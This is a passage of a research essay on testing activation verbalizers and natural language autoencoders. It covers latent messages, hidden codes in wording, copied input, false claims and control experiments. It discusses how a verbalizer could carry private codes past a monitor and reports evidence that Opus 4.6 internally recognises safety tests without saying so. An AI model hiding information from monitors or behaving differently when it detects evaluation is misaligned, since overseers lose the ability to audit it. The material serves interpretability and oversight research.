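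Zhang and Emu measured how much of LatentMAS's effect remains when the message comes from another problem, and how much depends on having the right message. With Qwen3-4B on competition math problems, the messages raised accuracy by 15.0 points. Another problem's message gave 8.3 of those points, and the right content added the other 6.7. On GSM8K, receiving any message lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and the right content raised it by 5.2, for a total loss of 1.0 point. Messages can therefore have content worth translating even when their total effect is small. The samples were small, with 60 competition problems and 100 from GSM8K, and the split was different with Qwen3-8B.

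In another test, the receiver produced a message for itself in the same way as the sender did, with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, that message worked about as well as the sender's. So a translation of the sender's message might score well because it describes steps the receiver could have worked out alone.

### Adding a verbalization to the swap experiment

Gazzaev and colleagues leave a comparison with text for future work, but their design could include a verbalization with few changes.

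The version with a single late message is the best one to use. It adds 15.2 points to the no-message score instead of 8.2, so there is more effect to measure. It also avoids a complication of repeated exchanges, where giving one agent words changes the vectors it sends back and everything that follows.

In Dream-7B, the larger of the two models that Gazzaev and colleagues used, the adapter places the message in front of the receiver's input as four vectors. A verbalizer would read only these vectors, without the question, and its text would then replace them. The embeddings of ordinary words fit in the same position. Since only the adapter was trained on latent messages, the receiver should read words as well as it did before. This avoids much of the problem with the text condition in Interlat.

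The experimenter would run the same 1,000 questions with the verbalization, with a verbalization from another question, and with the sender's fact written out in full. If the receiver scored 84% with the verbalization, the verbalization would retain 11.4 points of the 15.2-point gain, or 75%. The score with another question's verbalization would show how much of that retained gain depends on what the text means, and the score with the written-out fact would show how well the receiver uses the fact in words.

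The correct verbalization may be much shorter than the sender's fact. Gazzaev and colleagues trained the QASC adapter to preserve the right answer's label, so the four vectors may contain little more than a choice among eight options, which takes three bits. "The answer is probably C" would then be a good translation. A verbalizer that explained the science behind the answer would be adding its own material, even if the explanation was true and helped the receiver.

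Another of their tasks would make such additions easy to spot. One agent knows which of ten slots it needs but not what the slots contain, and the other has the full table of codes but doesn't know which slot to look up. With messages in both directions, Dream-7B solved every case, compared with 9.8% without messages and none with messages from another example. The experimenter knows in advance that the request must identify a slot and the reply a code. If a verbalized request names the wrong slot, the verbalizer has made a mistake. If it names the right slot but the other agent returns the wrong code, the problem is in how that agent uses the words.

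## When a translation passes the test without being true

In the house with the key, "The sender is standing in the cellar" sends the receiver to the right room without mentioning the key. Trained verbalizers can produce texts like this because they are trained to write texts that work, whether or not the texts are true. The text may contain a private code or copy the model's input. The verbalizer may add conclusions that the vector did not contain, and the receiver may fill in what the text leaves out. An experimenter can check for each of these separately.

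### Codes in the wording

A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could come to use "furthermore" as a sign that the input is in French. The word would improve the reconstruction, but readers wouldn't know what it signaled. Rewording the text while keeping its meaning would destroy such a code and lower the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs for this by paraphrasing the verbalizations, shuffling the bullet points, or translating the text into French before reconstructing the activations. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drops did not grow during training.

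Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially, possibly more so late in training. One summarized the verbalization in two or three sentences, and the other removed claims that contradicted each other. These drops are hard to interpret because both rewrites removed content as well as changing the wording. A summary that leaves out the user's occupation will give a worse reconstruction even if the wording contains no code. An experimenter could separate the two causes by deleting the same claims from the original and leaving the other sentences word for word. Lost content would explain the drop if FVE fell as much as it did with the summary, but a smaller fall would mean the original wording probably carried information too.

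Contradictory claims can also carry information that a reader could understand. The verbalization for the carrot couplet gave several incompatible endings, most of which involved a rabbit. Keeping only one ending would make the text more coherent but hide how consistently the rabbit came up.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï used a model not involved in the NLA's training to paraphrase 60 verbalizations. Denamganaï measured how far each paraphrase turned the rebuilt vector, as a share of the angle to a vector rebuilt from another conversation's verbalization. The median was 2.1%. Shuffling the words of the original turned the vector by 15.2%, which Denamganaï takes as a sign that the pair's shared conventions concern word order. This is weak evidence of a code, because ordinary English also depends on word order.

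Although the median effect was small, about 5% of the paraphrases worsened reconstruction by more than 25%, and a reader can't tell which ones from the text. The paraphrasing model also came from the same family as the NLA, Qwen2.5-7B, so it might have kept wording habits that the two share.

Another check is to change the reconstructor. Denamganaï describes an experiment in which Audrey Anurin gave one model's verbalizations to another model's reconstructor. The second reconstructor could still use the texts, but the switch lost the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Some of that loss may come from a private code, and some from differences between the models, which need not encode the same aspects of a text.

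None of these checks can detect a code made of false statements. If a verbalizer described every French text as a recipe, a paraphrase of the description or a translation into French would still mention a recipe. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* shows, using a verbalizer that started from false descriptions, that such texts can score nearly as well as ordinary ones. Detecting this kind of code requires checking whether the statements are true.

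### Copying the input

The reconstructor is built from the target model's own lower layers. If the verbalization quotes the target's input, those layers can recompute much of the original activation. A receiver given the quotation as a prompt can repeat the computation in the same way. The verbalization then passes the test, but an auditor who already has the input learns nothing new from it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizations sometimes quote the input word for word. They point out that the verbalizer can't copy every input in full, because a verbalization has fewer than 500 tokens and many training inputs were longer. This is only limited reassurance, because the last 12 tokens of the input were enough for an FVE of 0.64 in Bazzani and Mossing's experiment. Anurin concluded that much of the reconstruction quality of the publicly released NLAs comes from common-sense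 summaries of the prompt.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested how much of a verbalizer's success the input can explain. The study used six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses, and two existing methods that are not NLAs. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about all the activations at one layer. Patchscopes puts a single activation into a copy of the model with no extra training. The study counted Patchscopes as correct if the answer appeared with the activation at any layer. As a baseline, the study gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, with no activations.

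| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| input text only | 64% | 68% |

The activations gave no advantage on average. Li and colleagues then trained another model on 8.8 million passages to recover a text from its activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama answering from the recovered texts again averaged 64% over the six kinds of question. LIT could therefore have done as well by recovering the input and answering from that. The experiment doesn't prove that LIT works this way, but it does show that these questions aren't enough to determine whether it does.

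Jakkli and colleagues, in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, call this problem text inversion. Activation oracles are especially prone to it because they are trained mostly to give the words near an activation. A longer account of the same work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes a test that keeps the words the same but changes the model's situation. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete problem and one that lacked necessary information. In one pair, for example, one problem gave a pool's length and width, and the other gave only the floor area. The researchers took neutral phrases from the solutions to the complete problems, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted them into the solutions to the incomplete ones.

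The oracle read the activations for these phrases, and the researchers asked it whether the model was missing information. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. A probe on the same activations would help interpret this result, because the missing information may have left little trace at those words.

In another test, Jakkli and colleagues changed an earlier step in a solution so that the model would stop to check its work for a different reason, but kept the words at the tested position the same. The oracle gave the new reason in 8 of 15 cases. Each time, it repeated a keyword from just before that position, so an oracle that could only recover nearby text would have done the same.

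Other experiments show that verbalizers can read more than the input. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which introduced the method, uses test questions whose answers are not in the input text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested NLAs in a similar way in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained three versions of each of four models, one to hint at "moon", one at "ship" and one at "snow", without ever saying the word. All the versions received the same prompts, which contained none of the words. The right secret word appeared in the verbalizations at 12% to 25% of positions in the prompts, and either of the wrong words at 2.8% at most.

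The text was identical, so copying can't explain the difference. The verbalizer's own knowledge can't explain it either, because Torrielli and colleagues used the released verbalizers without training them on the altered models. The information must have come from the activations. Jakkli and colleagues also found that an oracle detected a weak steering vector for pirates before its effect was visible in the model's output.

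Training can make copying less useful. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes training an oracle on questions it can't answer by recovering nearby text. This modestly reduced both vagueness and made-up answers.

### Answers the verbalizer works out itself

Suppose a model has read "4 * 7 =" but has not calculated the answer yet. A verbalizer that recognizes the problem could do the multiplication and write "28". The number is correct, but the claim that the model has already calculated it is false. A receiver may even do better with the text than with the vector.

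Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer could make inferences like this. They speculate that it is less able to make them than a model that can reread the whole conversation, because it sees only one activation. That seems reasonable for conclusions that draw on many parts of a conversation, but seeing only one activation doesn't prevent the inference when that activation identifies both numbers in a multiplication.

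An experimenter can detect added knowledge by giving the verbalizer facts that the target model doesn't have. Li and colleagues made up people's names and attributes, such as a favorite food, and trained a verbalizer on these facts before teaching it to read activations. The target model had learned the same facts in one condition but not in the other, where a faithful verbalizer should not have reported them.

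| Method | Target had learned the facts | Target had not learned the facts |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 24% | 27% |
| Patchscopes | 35% | 37% |

These are averages over six attributes. Both methods did at least as well when the target lacked the relevant information, so the answers must have come from the verbalizer's own memory or from guessing. Guessing contributed, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes gets many attempts at each question.

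The opposite test, in which only the target had learned the facts, is harder to interpret. Both methods scored zero on every attribute. But in a related experiment, even a probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 25%, about the same as LIT, so the activations may have contained too little information for any method to read.

An easier check is to run the verbalizer without an activation. Jakkli and colleagues did this with questions about politically sensitive subjects that Qwen models censor, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Their verbalizer, an oracle fine-tuned from a Qwen model, sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Its weights already contained the censored facts, so its answers were not evidence that it had read those facts from the target.

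### Gaps the receiver fills in

A receiver with knowledge of American geography will supply the word "Texas" when given "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State", though neither phrase contains it. This does little harm if the reader has the same knowledge. It becomes misleading when the receiver fills in a fact that the text doesn't imply and the experimenter credits the text with it.

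The invented people show how easily this can happen. In one version of the dataset, Li and colleagues gave them attributes that fit the usual associations of their names. A model that had never seen these people guessed their countries correctly 36% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the attributes among the names, it was right 2% of the time. Before the shuffle, a verbalization containing only a name would seem to preserve a good deal of information about the country.

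A no-message baseline doesn't correct for guessing the country from the name, because without a message the receiver doesn't have the name. The experimenter needs another baseline whose text includes the name but not the country. Using facts that nobody could guess, like the random strings in the swap controls of Cheng and colleagues, also helps.

Reconstructors also fill in details that a verbalization omits. They learn to return roughly the average of the activations that fit a text, so one trained mostly on English will tend to produce an English-like activation when the verbalization doesn't mention a language. That activation will often be close to the original, and the omission will go unnoticed until someone tests a text in another language.

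### How often the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input from verbalizations by the NLA for Opus 4.6 and compare them with the actual text. Many were false, and the share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage on Korean history, a verbalization might be right that the text is about records of the Joseon dynasty, but include a king or a quotation that isn't in it. Most false claims were still related to the passage. For example, one verbalization mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that the passage did not refer to.

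Training doesn't remove the errors partly because they can improve the score. The wrong title, for example, still gives the reconstructor the correct topic, Korean court history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims related to the passage did more harm than deleting unrelated false claims. Both trends were noisy, so the effect of deleting a single claim is weak evidence of whether that claim is true.

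Repetition is another clue that a claim is true. The researchers also verbalized the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and found that true claims were more likely than false ones to appear at several of those tokens. But a verbalizer can repeat its mistakes. The ones that Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested kept mentioning books whatever the secret word was.

The results look worse for a smaller model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports figures from *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* for the verbalizer with a normal start. A judge found 21% of its claims plausible at the beginning of reinforcement learning and 7.6% at the end. The judge may have been strict, but the claims became less plausible while the reconstructions improved.

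All these checks concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. They don't give an error rate for claims about what the model believes or intends.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction can't certify such claims. Their argument has three premises:

1. The reconstruction score depends only on how close the rebuilt vector is to the original.
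2. To bring the vector close, a text has to identify the right state. It doesn't have to describe what the state does.
3. A claim about what the state does can affect the score only by moving the rebuilt vector. A false claim that moves it to the same place gets the same score as a true one.

A text can score well and still be unfaithful, because it can give the state a role that the state doesn't play. Their example is a verbalization with two parts. The first links the state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, wouldn't change the score much. Changing the state itself, as in the Dallas experiment, would distinguish between these versions.

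One objection is that words about a state's role do affect the reconstruction. Changing "reward" to "penalty" produced a vector that changed Opus's answers. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word selects a different region of the activation space, and that the researchers had to observe the model's answers to learn what a vector from that region does, because the score alone would not have shown it.

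In the deletion experiment, true claims helped reconstruction more than false ones, which suggests another objection. Šekrst and Geld note that every deleted claim was about the input, so none of them described what a state does. They also think closeness explains the ordering, because a claim that is nearly right moves the vector to nearly the right place, and true claims are on average the closest. They argue that if the score penalized falsehood itself, training should have reduced the share of false claims, but it did not.

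The conclusion is hard to dispute as a point about guarantees, because it follows almost directly from the definition of the score. It doesn't establish how often true explanations score higher in practice. If an activation encodes an intention to soften bad news, an explanation that mentions that intention should usually produce a closer reconstruction than one that mentions social class, and an experiment can measure how much closer.

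### Changing one claim

Denamganaï made such a measurement with claims about the input, using 40 conversations and a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned each candidate text into a vector, and the text whose vector was closer to the original activation won the comparison.

The correct verbalization won all 320 comparisons against verbalizations of other conversations. Denamganaï then had a language model change a single claim in each verbalization, for instance replacing "trademark" with "copyright", and leave nearly everything else as it was. A judge model checked that the meaning had changed. The original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations, and the 95% interval ran from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

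The geometry explains why a false claim costs so little. The vectors that the reconstructor builds from the original verbalizations already miss the true activations by about 22 degrees. Changing one token turns the rebuilt vector by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. A step at right angles barely increases the distance:

cos⁻¹(cos 22° × cos 1.6°) ≈ 22.06°

The measured increase in error for a false rival was also 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees, so the score penalized rewording a true text about thirty times as much as it penalized a false text that kept the original wording.

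The reconstructor may still be somewhat sensitive to truth. Mechanically swapping single words, without trying to make a claim false, gave 48% to 51%, slightly below the 60.2%. The measure of closeness may also discard useful information. A small trained classifier was much better than the angle at telling original verbalizations from reworded ones, but Denamganaï has not tried it on the false rivals.

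The test covers one released NLA, and only those claims that can be checked against the conversation. It doesn't show whether the reconstructor would do better or worse with claims about plans and intentions. It also assumes that the original verbalization is true. If a claim was already false before Denamganaï changed it, both texts were wrong, and there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor either. If that happened in half of the comparisons, an overall success rate of 60.2% would mean about 70% in the rest. Checking the original claims first would give a fairer result.

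The test favors the NLA in other respects. The reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer, and the comparison used the original activation, which a person reading the text can't see or interpret. Denamganaï suggests adding comparisons with false rivals to the training, so that a verbalizer is rewarded for details that rule them out.

### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed NLAs, recommend reading NLA output for themes rather than treating each sentence as a finding. They also recommend giving more weight to claims that recur and confirming important conclusions by other methods. This advice fits the evidence on false claims, and following it has led to discoveries.

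Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizations showed the model focusing on that language well before it answered, in one case before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. That discovery didn't require any sentence in the verbalizations to be accurate.

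They also studied whether Opus recognizes safety tests without saying so. They verbalized 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any verbalization referred to being tested. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the share of flagged transcripts or left it the same. Steering the model toward the idea of being tested raised the share, and steering it away lowered it.

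Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. They object that the state might represent artificial prompts or a benchmark's format, since most of these manipulations would change those in the same way. The steering experiment only partly answers this objection, because its vector came from prompts stating that the model was being tested and may contain more than a belief about being tested.

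Their broader objection is that confirmation is hardest where auditors need it most. An auditor can look for faulty training data, but there is no record of a production model's hidden intentions. Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by creating the internal state themselves. Denamganaï suggests steering a model in two different ways while it reads the same transcript. Someone who saw only the transcript could not tell the two cases apart, so a verbalizer that did would have to be using the activations. The experimenter would still need to confirm separately that the steering had produced the intended state.

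### Controls for a sound test

The receiver from the earlier examples answers 40% of questions correctly with no message and 80% with the vector. The table gives invented results for this receiver with a verbalization and with three controls.

| What the receiver gets | Correct answers | Function retained |
|---|---|---|
| the verbalization | 72% | 80% |
| a paraphrase by an unrelated model | 70% | 75% |
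| an excerpt from the input, equally long | 71% | 78% |
| the verbalization with one claim made false | 71% | 78% |

The paraphrase keeps most of the function, so a code in the wording can't explain much of the result. The paraphrasing model should come from a different family than the verbalizer and should not see the vector or the questions. Otherwise it might correct the text or add answers of its own.

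If the input excerpt works nearly as well as the verbalization, the verbalization may still be accurate, but the test gives no evidence that it contains anything beyond the input. A stricter version would give an unrelated model the whole input and have it write a description of the same length as the verbalization. The experimenter could also choose questions whose answers aren't in the input, as Torrielli and colleagues did with the secret words.

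The false rival hardly changes the result, so the test doesn't support the claim that the experimenter altered. It is best to alter claims that predict a particular behavior. If "cellar" becomes "attic", a receiver that uses the claim should go to the attic, and that is much clearer evidence than a slightly lower score. Small effects need large samples, and reducing the standard error in Denamganaï's test from 6.7 points to 2 would take about 400 conversations instead of 35.

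A fourth control is to repeat the test with **a receiver that did not train with the verbalizer**. This receiver needs its own scores with the vector and with no message, because it may be better or worse at the task. If it can't read the vector, the experimenter can compare the verbalization with a correct sentence written by a person. A large drop with the new receiver could mean that the first pair shared a code, or that the new receiver lacks knowledge the first one used to fill gaps. Adding the missing facts to the text would help show which explanation is right.
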